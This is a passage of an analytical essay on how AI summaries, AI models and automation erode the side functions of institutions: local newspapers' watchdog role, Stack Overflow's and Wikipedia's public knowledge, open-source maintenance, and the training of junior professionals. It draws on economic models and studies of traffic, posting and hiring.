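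Bell, a poor city of about 37,000 people near Los Angeles, is an extreme example. Its town manager, Robert Rizzo, started in 1993 on $72,000 a year. The local newspaper closed in the late 1990s, and by 2010 he was earning $787,637. The Los Angeles Times took over the local paper's role as a watchdog when it exposed his salary that year, more than a decade after the closure. Prosecutors charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million.

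### Telling a side function from nostalgia

People who miss an institution can easily think of good things it did. Sceptics see the disappearance of local newspapers as, in Truthout's phrase, "a merely sentimental loss". Their objection is reasonable, because the people who list the good things a paper did tend to be journalists and loyal readers, and they do so after it closes, when nobody can check whether it really did them.

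A better test is whether the loss measurably affects people who never used the institution. Former readers may regret losing a paper only out of habit, but habit can't explain an effect on people who never read it. The higher interest found in the borrowing study meets this test, because taxpayers who never read the local paper pay it too. The rise of extreme candidates meets it less clearly, because non-readers are also represented by whoever wins, but some of them may prefer an extreme candidate. Earlier research had linked newspapers to higher turnout, but turnout fails the test, at least in the Craigslist study, which is reassuring because it shows that the test can rule out a supposed benefit.

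The test can also miss real side functions. Merton's rain ceremony may strengthen the group that performs it without affecting anyone else, and a local paper may similarly make its readers feel that they belong to a town. Failing the test therefore doesn't rule out a side function, though passing it is good evidence of one.

Effects on outsiders can also be harmful. Gao and colleagues mention research on pollution from a DuPont chemical plant, which the local press played down because the company was the area's largest employer. Residents who never read the paper might have been better off if it had depended less on the company. For a bus route, the equivalent evidence would be whether closing it slowed down drivers or left nearby employers unable to fill jobs.

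### AI summaries and visits to news sites

Newspapers that moved online came to rely on search engines to send them readers, whose visits brought in advertising money and new subscribers. Since 2024 Google has placed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. Craigslist did the newspapers' advertising work more cheaply, but an AI summary does not do their reporting. Someone still has to attend the council meeting. The summary gives people the result without the visit that helped pay for it, so it reduces the newspaper's income and leaves its main cost in place. (AI used inside newsrooms might lower that cost, which is a separate matter.)

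The best evidence on how AI summaries affect clicks comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up. Summaries appeared for about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people clicked on ordinary results an average of 0.38 times when they saw the summary and 0.61 times when the extension hid it, so the summary reduced clicks by 38 percent. Agarwal and Sen later revised this figure to 39.8 percent. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

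The experiment covers only people who use Google on a desktop computer, and it counts clicks to all websites, not just news sites. The overall loss it implies is also smaller than the headline figure. Total clicks fell by about 16 percent if searches with a summary would otherwise have produced as many clicks as other searches.

Publishers report larger losses. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports, using data from the analytics company Chartbeat, that page views from Google Search fell by 34 percent in the year to December 2025 and that chatbots sent less than 1 percent of page views. Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026) updates the Chartbeat figure to 40 percent for the year to July 2026. AI summaries probably caused a good part of this decline, but other things have changed too. UCLA Anderson Review's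 *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff. Google did not introduce the summaries until after the first two of those years.

Google disputes that there is a general decline in clicks to websites. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Google's head of search, Liz Reid, describing total clicks as "relatively stable". Publishers and Google could both be right if other kinds of site have gained the clicks that publishers lost, though Google has an obvious interest in the question.

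Publishers can also lose search traffic while keeping most of their audience. Search Engine Land reports that total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6 percent from 2024 to 2025, since more people came directly or through messages. *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far* (Southern, 2026) describes a national paper that is gaining subscribers and has not lost readers since the summaries reached France. But small publishers lost 60 percent of their search traffic over two years, compared with 22 percent for large ones. A small-town paper is much less likely than Le Monde to have a popular app or a large staff to win subscribers.

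The closures began long before AI summaries. Fortune (2025) reports that the number of American newspapers fell from 7,325 in 2005 to 4,490 in 2025, and most of that decline came before 2024. Closures have since accelerated. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 26 more counties lost their last local source of news in a year, the largest increase in at least five years, bringing the number of counties without one to 238. A 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois spanning five counties now has essentially no local journalism. The timing fits the fall in search traffic, but it does not show that AI summaries closed these papers, many of which were already weak.

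### What has taken over

Premise 5 is false for classified ads. Craigslist handled them better than newspapers did and usually charged nothing. National politics is also easy to follow without a local paper. It is unclear whether the premise holds for reporting on local government, or for the political news that people used to come across while looking for something else.

New outlets have taken up some of the reporting. Northwestern University's journalism school counted more than 300 local news start-ups in five years, most of them online only (announcement reproduced in Kennedy 2025, *Digital startups are a bright spot*). Philanthropists support many such sites. In *Three if by Medford*, Kennedy argues that the new sites are often better than the papers they replaced, which chains had stripped of local staff and which he calls "ghost newspapers." He is right that a closure matters less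 when the paper had already stopped covering its town. The Craigslist study suggests how some papers came to stop.

Start-ups are too few, and mostly in the wrong places, to fill the gaps. About 75 opened in the year to October 2026, while 170 newspapers closed or merged, according to 久遠 (2026) in the Japanese trade publication Media Innovation. Axios' *Most U.S. counties have little to no local news sources* (2024) reports that nearly 90 percent of new independent sites were in metropolitan areas. None of the 740 local sites that belonged to larger networks covered a county that previously had no local news. One would expect this if the sites depend on donors and subscribers, since cities have more of both. Residents of a poor rural county may need a council reporter just as much, but they are less able to pay for one.

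Public money could fund local news in these places, and public radio stations already provide some. But the announcement that Kennedy reproduces warns that federal funding cuts could worsen the shortage. Local levies are another possible source. Any such funding has to be set up so that politicians can't control the reporters who investigate them, a problem that advertising mostly avoided.

Google has begun paying some publishers. Abu-Fadel reports that about 400, including The Washington Post and CNN, take part in its licensing trial. Agarwal and Sen note that small publishers have less power to negotiate such deals. Licensing could therefore help sustain national reporting but do little for a county paper.

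The evidence for premise 5 is thus strongest in rural areas. It is less clear in cities, partly because the studies of what communities lost are getting old. Gao and colleagues found that a closure raised borrowing costs just as much in states with high internet use, so the web had not replaced local papers as watchdogs. But their data end in 2015, before most of the recent start-ups existed. A better test now would compare borrowing costs in counties where a non-profit site has replaced a closed newspaper with those in similar counties where nothing has.

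## Question-and-answer sites, Wikipedia and open-source software

A newspaper pays its reporters, so a donor or a tax can in principle replace the advertising it has lost. Money helps less when an institution runs on unpaid work. Programmers answer strangers' questions on the website Stack Overflow for free, volunteers write Wikipedia, and much software contains code that people gave away. Many of these contributors started as users. If users get what they need from AI models instead, contributions can dwindle however much money the institution has.

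### Answers that help the next person

On Stack Overflow, an expert might spend twenty minutes explaining how to fix an error, and thousands of people with the same error can then find the explanation through a search engine. The person who asked wanted only to fix her own program, so the public record is a side function of her question. If she asks an AI model instead, she still gets her answer, but nobody else can read it.

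Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that a public thread also has a date, other users' objections, and perhaps a warning that the fix stopped working in version 3, which a private answer lacks. Without such a thread, members of one team put the same question to their AI agents five times and get five slightly different answers.

This matters little if the AI can give each of them a good answer in seconds, but it matters more if that answer depends on the kind of public thread people no longer write, or if a fix takes hours to find and each person has to find it again.

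### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow opened in 2008 and became the largest site where programmers asked each other for help. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measured its effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with four similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were about mathematics, which it was then bad at.

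Six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had 25 percent fewer posts than a comparison with other sites implied. The average loss over the six months was lower, at 15 percent, because people took time to adopt ChatGPT. The researchers consider 25 percent a lower bound, since some users of the other sites had ChatGPT too. Posts fell most for popular programming languages such as Python, probably because the model was trained on more text about them.

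That loss now looks small. The table uses counts from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Year | New questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% a year since 2020 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

In September 2026 the site received 969 questions, compared with about 207,000 in its busiest month, March 2014. Counts for recent months depend on when someone runs the query. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions and Cornelißen reports 1,705. The counts also exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

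AI was not the only cause. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline from 2014, long before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which met an obstacle such as closure, silence or an unexplained negative score. But if questions had kept falling by 15 percent a year after 2022, 2025 would have had about 820,000, more than seven times the actual number. That rate overstates the older decline, because 2020 was an unusually busy year.

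The two explanations also fit together. In Hirschman's terms, programmers who disliked the moderation had no good exit until AI provided one. The fall then got steeper every year, as one would expect in a spiral like the bus line's, where fewer questions attract fewer experts and so get fewer answers. But better AI models would produce the same pattern, and the counts can't distinguish between these causes.

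Stack Overflow the company is doing better than its public question-and-answer site. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community, who argued that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". In the company's own survey, 64 percent of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder ones and visiting to check AI answers. The company now sells businesses a system for organising their internal knowledge. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), its chief executive said that "Stack is far from dead".

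He is right about the organisation, which is undergoing a conversion much like that of the March of Dimes. The archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers also remains. But the site's institution of programmers answering each other in public has nearly dissolved, and a product for businesses does not replace it for everyone else.

### Which questions disappeared

Many questions on Stack Overflow repeated earlier ones. If those are the questions people now ask AI instead, the public has lost very little, since the answers are already in the archive.

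The early evidence counted against this view. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that novices and experts cut back by similar amounts, and that readers voted on the remaining posts much as before. If ChatGPT had removed mainly bad questions, the average score should have risen. An earlier version of the research, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), counted the votes each post received in its first five weeks.

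Later data give the objection more support. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 54 percent. The basic questions that disappeared were mostly on subjects that already had many threads, so they were the ones most likely to be duplicates.

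But these are shares of a shrinking total. If the same percentages held across the whole site, Stack Overflow would have received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and only about 2,000 in December 2025, a drop of nearly 90 percent even as their share rose. Some advanced questions were surely duplicates too, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were.

### Whether social ties protected Reddit

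Reddit also has communities where programmers ask for help. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared them with Stack Overflow in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*. For each of 50 popular topics, they compared the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. After the release, questions on Stack Overflow fell markedly, and its daily visits were about 12 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The Reddit communities showed no decline.

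Burtch and colleagues think Reddit's "social fabric" protected it. People used Stack Overflow to exchange information, which a machine can supply, but they also came to Reddit for one another's company. Burtch and colleagues found that newer members, who had had less time to form ties, were the most likely to stop asking questions on Stack Overflow. This fits their explanation, but newcomers also tend to ask easier questions, which ChatGPT could answer. The finding also fits poorly with del Rio-Chanona's finding that experienced users cut back just as much, though that result covered answers as well as questions.

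If social ties were the main protection, Reddit's more impersonal communities should have suffered. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities where people want facts, such as legal advice and technical support, with 90 hobby communities of similar size. Posts in the factual communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones in the first six months. The true change could have been zero, but the result rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

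As a check, they also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its effect must have been zero. Communities for idle curiosity, such as one that explains things as if to a five-year-old, had already been losing about 18 percent of their posts a year for at least five years before ChatGPT's release, so the 18 percent they lost afterward isn't clear evidence that people switched to AI.

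Ibrahim and Zaki's results for 2024 and 2025 are harder to interpret. Posts in the factual communities rose by 24 percent relative to hobby groups, but during this period Google made a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced its AI summaries. They tested whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human ones, and found that AI-written posts had grown by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the factual communities. Their evidence about replies is weaker, because neither of their detectors could reliably recognise comments written by two of the four AI models they tried.

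Reddit survived a technology that could answer many of its questions, but social ties are only one possible reason. Its users can also ask for opinions and advice about messy personal situations, and Stack Overflow's moderators would have closed such questions. That strictness may have hurt Stack Overflow. It produced an excellent archive of clear questions with definite answers, but those were also the questions AI could answer most easily.

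### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Losing readers threatens Wikipedia more slowly than it threatens a question-and-answer site, because Wikipedia's articles don't depend directly on readers asking questions. People usually become editors after reading for a while and noticing a mistake, and the site depends on donations from readers. Someone who gets Wikipedia's information from an AI summary sees neither the edit button nor the appeal for donations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that researchers had already named this problem the "paradox of re-use" when Google began showing Wikipedia facts in its search results.

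Human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8 percent over a year, according to PPC Land, but total visits rose because visits by automated programs collecting text increased by more than human visits fell. Total visits are a poor measure of the site's health because these programs use its servers but do not correct its articles or donate.

An 8 percent loss is small compared with Stack Overflow's. If it continued at the same rate, Wikipedia would lose more than half of its readers in nine years, but a single year can't establish that it will. Editors matter most, and the evidence about them is mixed. Han and colleagues cite research showing that participation in Wikipedia declined after generative AI arrived, while Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that found only bounded effects on contributions. Wikipedia could lose many readers without much harm if the few who would have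 become editors keep coming.

### A model of open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change for free. Maintainers fix and update packages of this code, which programmers use in their own software. Users rarely pay, but their attention is valuable because someone who reads a package's documentation may hire its maintainer, buy a paid version or report a bug.

In vibe coding, a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it, choosing the packages itself. The person may never learn which packages the program contains. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of the consequences in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. It works as follows:

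1. A developer pays to write a package before she knows how good it will be. Most packages turn out ordinary and a few turn out excellent.
2. She can keep it to herself or share it. Sharing costs a fixed amount, τ, for documentation and upkeep, and earns her a reward, π, for each user.
3. Better packages attract more users, so she shares hers only if it is good enough for the reward to cover the cost. The number of shared packages is then proportional to π/τ.
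4. New developers keep joining until the expected reward only just covers the cost of writing a package. Writing one is cheaper when there are many good packages to build on, so growth feeds on itself, and so does decline.
5. AI agents arrive, and a share v of users switch to them. Agents make every package easier to use and new ones cheaper to write. But their users never see the maintainer's website, so the average reward per user falls from π to π(1 − v).

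Easier development encourages people to write packages, but the lost reward discourages them. The table shows which effect is larger when 70 percent of use goes through agents. Its figures come from putting Koren and colleagues' preferred values into their formulas, with the lower of their two values for how readily people switch to agents.

| | Only developers use agents | Other users switch too |
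|---|---|---|
| Packages written | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

In the right-hand column, agents cut the cost of writing a package by about 12 percent, while the reward falls by 70 percent. The left-hand column describes a period when AI is mainly a tool for professionals and open source flourishes, so a few good years for open source would not refute the model.

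Koren and colleagues calculate that the reward per user could fall by only 11 percent without reducing the number of developers. To stay within that limit, each person who uses an agent would have to bring maintainers 84 percent as much as a direct user does. But fewer developers can still serve users well. By the same formulas, users would be as well off as before AI if the reward fell by 45 percent, because easier software would make up for having less to choose from. Each person who uses an agent would then have to bring maintainers only about 35 percent as much as a direct user does.

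### Evidence for and against the model

The best supporting case is Tailwind CSS, a popular package for designing web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue was down nearly 80 percent. The model predicts this combination of more use and less reward. However, this is one business, and AI may also have reduced demand for the products it sells, which would hurt revenue even if people still read the documentation.

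There is much less evidence that lower rewards lead to fewer packages. Koren and colleagues document falling attention but not a fall in the number of packages shared. Research on the subject is also recent. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes itself as the first known study of how generative AI affects knowledge sharing in open-source communities.

Much of the support for open source doesn't depend on attention from individual users. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly by paying employees to work on it. A company that relies on a package has a reason to maintain it whether or not anyone visits its website. In the model, if about 35 percent of maintainers' rewards came from such sources, users would be no worse off even if people with agents contributed nothing. Large projects may well meet that condition, but a small package run by one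 volunteer probably doesn't.

The calculation also assumes that sharing a package takes as much work as before, although AI can write documentation and repair bugs. If the work and the reward both fell by 70 percent, people would share as many packages as before, but their average quality would be lower. AI can also add work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20 percent of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text, which volunteers spent hours checking.

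Agents may eventually need fewer packages because they can write simple functions themselves, which would make some losses harmless. But when a maintainer fixes a security flaw in a shared package, everyone who uses it can install the fix. If a thousand agents have each written their own version, someone has to find and fix the flaw in each version separately.

### AI as contributor or customer

AI could also write the public record. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers soon after ChatGPT appeared, but it has now launched a test version of a site where agents share solutions and check one another's. This is promising because it doesn't rely on people volunteering their time. An agent that has spent an hour finding a fix can publish it with almost no extra effort, and it can run the code to see whether the fix works.

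An AI agent that solves a problem can publish the solution only if someone lets it. Companies have good reasons to stop agents from describing faults in their private systems, and most people using an agent won't think about the next person with the same problem. Sites will also need to keep out confident but false posts, like the bogus reports sent to the curl project. Code is easier to check than legal or medical advice because it can be run.

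AI companies could also pay for the content they use. Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, and PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from licensing its data in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow has less bargaining power than Reddit because its users publish under licences that let others reuse their posts, and because it has few new posts to sell.

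These payments go to the company that owns the site, not to the people who wrote the answers for free. The money can keep the servers running without giving anyone a reason to post. An AI company could instead pay experts to answer questions, but it would have little reason to let rivals read the answers.

Payment suits open source better, since maintainers already need income. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. Agents could record this usage with little overhead. But a company that pays raises its own costs while its competitors use the same packages for free, so the companies would have to agree to pay together or governments would have to make them. Paying by use would also tempt people to fake usage.

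### Whether later models still need the sites

The models that replaced Stack Overflow were trained partly on its posts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that if people stopped posting, future models would have less to train on, and that AI-written text would be a poor substitute, like a photocopy of a photocopy.

Programming models have so far kept improving even though the number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell by 86 percent between 2023 and 2025. Koren and colleagues report that on a test of fixing real bugs in open-source projects, the best model solved about 2 percent in 2024, while a newer one solved 74 percent by early 2026. But models still had the site's old archive, and the test uses established projects that people had discussed for years, so it is a weaker test of whether a model can help with a package released last month.

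Agents that can try a fix, see it fail and try another can offer more than guesses on problems nobody has solved before. An engineer named Zaitsev was too pessimistic in telling Techzine that language models offer only "speculation and hallucinations" on such problems. Agents can also learn a lot about a new package from its code and documentation, but they can't easily find other people's experience there, such as a report that an update crashes on one make of laptop.

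People still describe such problems, but increasingly in private conversations with an AI. The company that runs the model may be able to learn from millions of these conversations, so its later models may do well without Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worried that this would entrench whichever company had the most users. A new competitor can't train on those conversations, and a programmer who doubts an answer can't check whether it worked for others.

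## Junior jobs and how professions train their successors

Programmers who can no longer find public answers can still learn from experienced colleagues, provided that firms go on hiring beginners. Most professions depend on this kind of training. Law firms, hospitals and banks train new experts while serving clients, and the clients' fees pay for both. If AI takes over the simple work that beginners do, firms may stop hiring them, even though the firms still need experts and the beginners, unlike passengers who give up the bus, have not chosen to leave.

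Besides serving clients, a profession's senior members set standards for good work, decide who may practise, and discipline or expel people who break the rules. Clients pay for a contract or an operation, so this work is a side function. It needs people who know the job well enough to judge how others do it, and nearly all of them began as juniors.

### Routine work as payment for training

A law graduate usually has little money to pay for her training, and a firm can't make her pay later because she is free to leave. Instead, she gives the firm her labour in exchange. Kellogg Insight gives the examples of bank interns who check spreadsheets, medical residents who draw blood, and new kitchen staff who chop vegetables for months or years. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) found that under the contract that is best for the employer, apprentices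 work harder than is efficient and earn little or nothing.

In *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) worked out how fast such an employer would teach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year above her living costs, and that everyone discounts the future at 10 percent a year, so a permanent income of $1 a year is worth $10 today. A junior who can already produce $110,000 a year could leave and earn that for herself. She will give it to the firm for another year only if she learns enough in that year to produce an extra $11,000 a year from then on, which would make up for the $110,000. Her output therefore has to grow by 10 percent a year, and the firm has no reason to teach her any faster.

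The firm also has to choose how much to teach her for free at the start. If it teaches her very little, she stays for a long time but does work of little value. If it teaches her a lot, her work is valuable but she soon has nothing left to stay for. Let s be her output at the start, H her output when fully trained, and r the discount rate. Training lasts ln(H/s)/r years. Her output grows as fast as the firm discounts the future, so each year of her work is worth s in today's money, and the firm's total gain is

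s × ln(H/s)/r.

The firm's gain is largest when s = H/e, where e is about 2.718. The firm should therefore teach her for free until she produces about 37 percent of what an expert does, which is $110,000 here, and then make her work for the rest of her training. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/e rule. In the example, she works for ten years, much longer than she needs to learn the job, and the firm gains $1.10 million.

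### When AI does the routine work

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, added AI to this theory. A junior is of little use until she can do better than the AI, so AI raises the minimum skill she needs. It can also increase how much an expert produces. Their expertise leverage ratio is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, the firm has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

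The law firm example has the same threshold if the firm has to start its juniors at or above the AI's level. The gains in the table are in today's money and leave out the cost of getting a graduate to her starting level.

| Output of AI alone | Output of a trained lawyer | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain per junior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $300,000 | | 10 years | $1.10 million |
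| $100,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $0.81 million |
| $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | $0.46 million |
| $400,000 | $600,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $1.62 million |

An AI that can do $100,000 of work makes no difference, because the firm already taught its juniors to do more than that at the start. At $250,000, the firm has less than two years of training left to sell. If it must also spend $500,000 on salary and supervision to get a graduate to the $250,000 level, it loses money and hires nobody, although each trained lawyer would still produce $50,000 a year more than the AI. Garicano also warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025) that high onboarding costs make collapse more likely.

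The last row has a ratio well below e, but the firm gains more than it did before AI. A ratio above e is therefore sufficient for training to remain worthwhile, but not necessary. The example also favors juniors by assuming that the firm can bill for everything a junior produces once she beats the AI. Clients may refuse to pay for the part that AI could do almost for free.

In terms of the five premises, the shared cost here is training. Automation leaves that cost in place but removes the routine work that paid for it, much as Craigslist removed the classified ads that had paid for political reporting.

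### Junior hiring since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on junior jobs comes from the records of ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to track monthly employment. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared young workers in the most and least exposed ones. They adjusted for changes at each firm, so that a struggling company's general hiring freeze would not count as an effect of AI. The first version, from August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, and the November version put the fall at 16 percent. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady.

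Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The three headline figures exaggerate how fast the gap has grown, because the researchers changed their measure. Under the new measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

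Several details fit the theory of apprenticeship. Firms were hiring fewer young people, with no sign that they were dismissing more. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task outright, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) adds an experiment in which managers read a description of entry-level tasks and said whether they would use AI instead of hiring another junior. Their willingness was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks required judgement than when they were standardised. The experiment measures only what managers say they would do, but its result is consistent with the payroll data.

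Critics have offered several other explanations. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring began at about the same time as ChatGPT, but they probably explain little, since the gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for interest rates or leave out computer jobs. Remote work is harder to dismiss, because studies disagree about its effect. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link with AI was much weaker after they accounted for remote work, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the link in the ADP data after doing the same.

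Education matters more, because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and in a second sample to a statistically insignificant 6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may harm young workers by replacing what they learned at college, in which case adjusting for education hides part of the effect. The end of an earlier boom is a weaker explanation. Exposed jobs for young people did unusually well compared with other jobs until mid-2020, so some later decline was to be expected, but they had returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have kept falling behind since.

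The most serious difficulty is that the gap is much smaller outside ADP's data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to rule out zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

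The newest data on graduates show no crisis either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was searching for work, was not unusually high for those months. This held even when they added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. The finding is reassuring about unemployment, but it doesn't show whether graduates are being trained in their professions. A law graduate who works in a shop counts as employed even though she is not learning to be a lawyer. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

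Firms are probably hiring fewer juniors for the work AI does best, and AI is probably part of the reason, but a 19 percent drop is probably too high an estimate for the whole country. Even a drop that large would not end a profession. If people work for 40 years and a profession that had been steady in size starts hiring 19 percent fewer beginners a year than before, it will be about 5 percent smaller after ten years and 19 percent smaller after 40. Payroll records can't show whether the juniors who do get jobs are learning as much as their predecessors did.

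### Why one firm can't solve the problem alone

A firm that expects to need experts in ten years might still not train them at a loss. As the economist Gary Becker explained, general skills are as useful to a rival as to the firm that taught them, so the rival can wait and hire the experts once they are trained.

Suppose training a lawyer now costs a firm $200,000 more than her work brings in. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her an extra $40,000 a year. The first firm can match the offer, but then the return on its $200,000 goes to her. Every firm wants the profession to have plenty of trained lawyers, but each does better if other firms train them.

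*The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains how routine work used to make it worthwhile for firms to train juniors whom rivals might poach. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so it recovered the cost of training her before she left. Without that income, the firm again risks losing her to a rival before it has recovered the cost.

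Juniors could in principle pay for their training by accepting lower salaries, but there is little sign of this so far. In the ADP data, young people's starting pay shows no clear relation to how exposed their occupation is. Rayo suggests that juniors could agree to work for lower pay for a long period after training, which puts the cost on them and ties them to one employer. Governments can also pay, as in Singapore, where the SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 percent of wages when firms provide certified training in judgement. Garicano also proposes that competitors share the cost through a training consortium. A profession that already licenses its members is well placed to organise one, because it could charge every firm a levy so that none could rely on the others to fund training. The professional body would then take on training as another task, and would have to persuade firms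 to pay for it.

### AI as a teacher

If AI can train people quickly and cheaply, firms may not need routine work to pay for it. Some evidence supports this. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. One small model produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors at less than a nine-hundredth of the cost per point gained. In an earlier study of 5,179 customer support agents, which Garicano describes, an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34 percent and helped them learn faster.

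In the law firm example, an AI tutor that cut the cost of bringing a graduate up to the AI's level from $500,000 to $100,000 would make her worth hiring again. But the GRE tests knowledge that is already written down, and the study measured only immediate gains. Recognizing when a client is hiding something is harder to teach in a lesson. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that people acquire judgement through "productive struggle" with methods and cases, which AI can cut short by doing the work for them. This is plausible, but ten years of contract review may not be the best kind of struggle, especially when employers had a financial reason to prolong it.

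Firms could instead have juniors check AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches such a career in call centres, where workers start by handling calls that an AI agent can't resolve, then evaluate quality, and later supervise operations. It leaves open whether firms will pay for this or just hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

Faster training would maintain the supply of people who can set standards, but it might make discipline harder. A senior lawyer who works beside a junior for years learns whether the junior cuts corners or lies to clients. An exam taken after six months with an AI tutor gives much less evidence of that, so a profession might have to require a period of supervised practice even when juniors don't need it to learn the technical work.

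### Waiting for a shortage

Firms may also start training again once experts become scarce and expensive. The theory supports this. If a shortage doubled the value of a trained lawyer's work to $600,000 while the AI stayed at $250,000, the firm's gain from training a junior would rise from $0.46 million to $2.19 million. Scarcity would also make graduates more willing to borrow for their training.

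The delay is a problem because training in that case would take almost nine years. Firms may also notice the shortage late. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers can mistake AI's plausible output for the skill of the people who used to produce it, and cut hiring before they discover the difference. Rohde's argument is theoretical and includes no new data, but the mistake is easy to make because people retire slowly. A profession with 40-year careers that hired nobody for ten years would still have three-quarters of its members.

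A firm that responds to the shortage by training juniors is betting that AI won't catch up before they finish their training. If AI is improving quickly, the firm may prefer to wait and pay its remaining experts more, even when they are expensive. Graduates deciding whether to enter the profession face the same bet and have more to lose.

A missing generation could affect the profession's other work long after hiring recovers. Twenty years later, the profession would lack the people who would normally take over its committees, because nobody hired them. It could ask older members to stay on or promote younger ones early, so the gap seems likely to disrupt this work for a decade or two rather than end it.

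### Professions without successors

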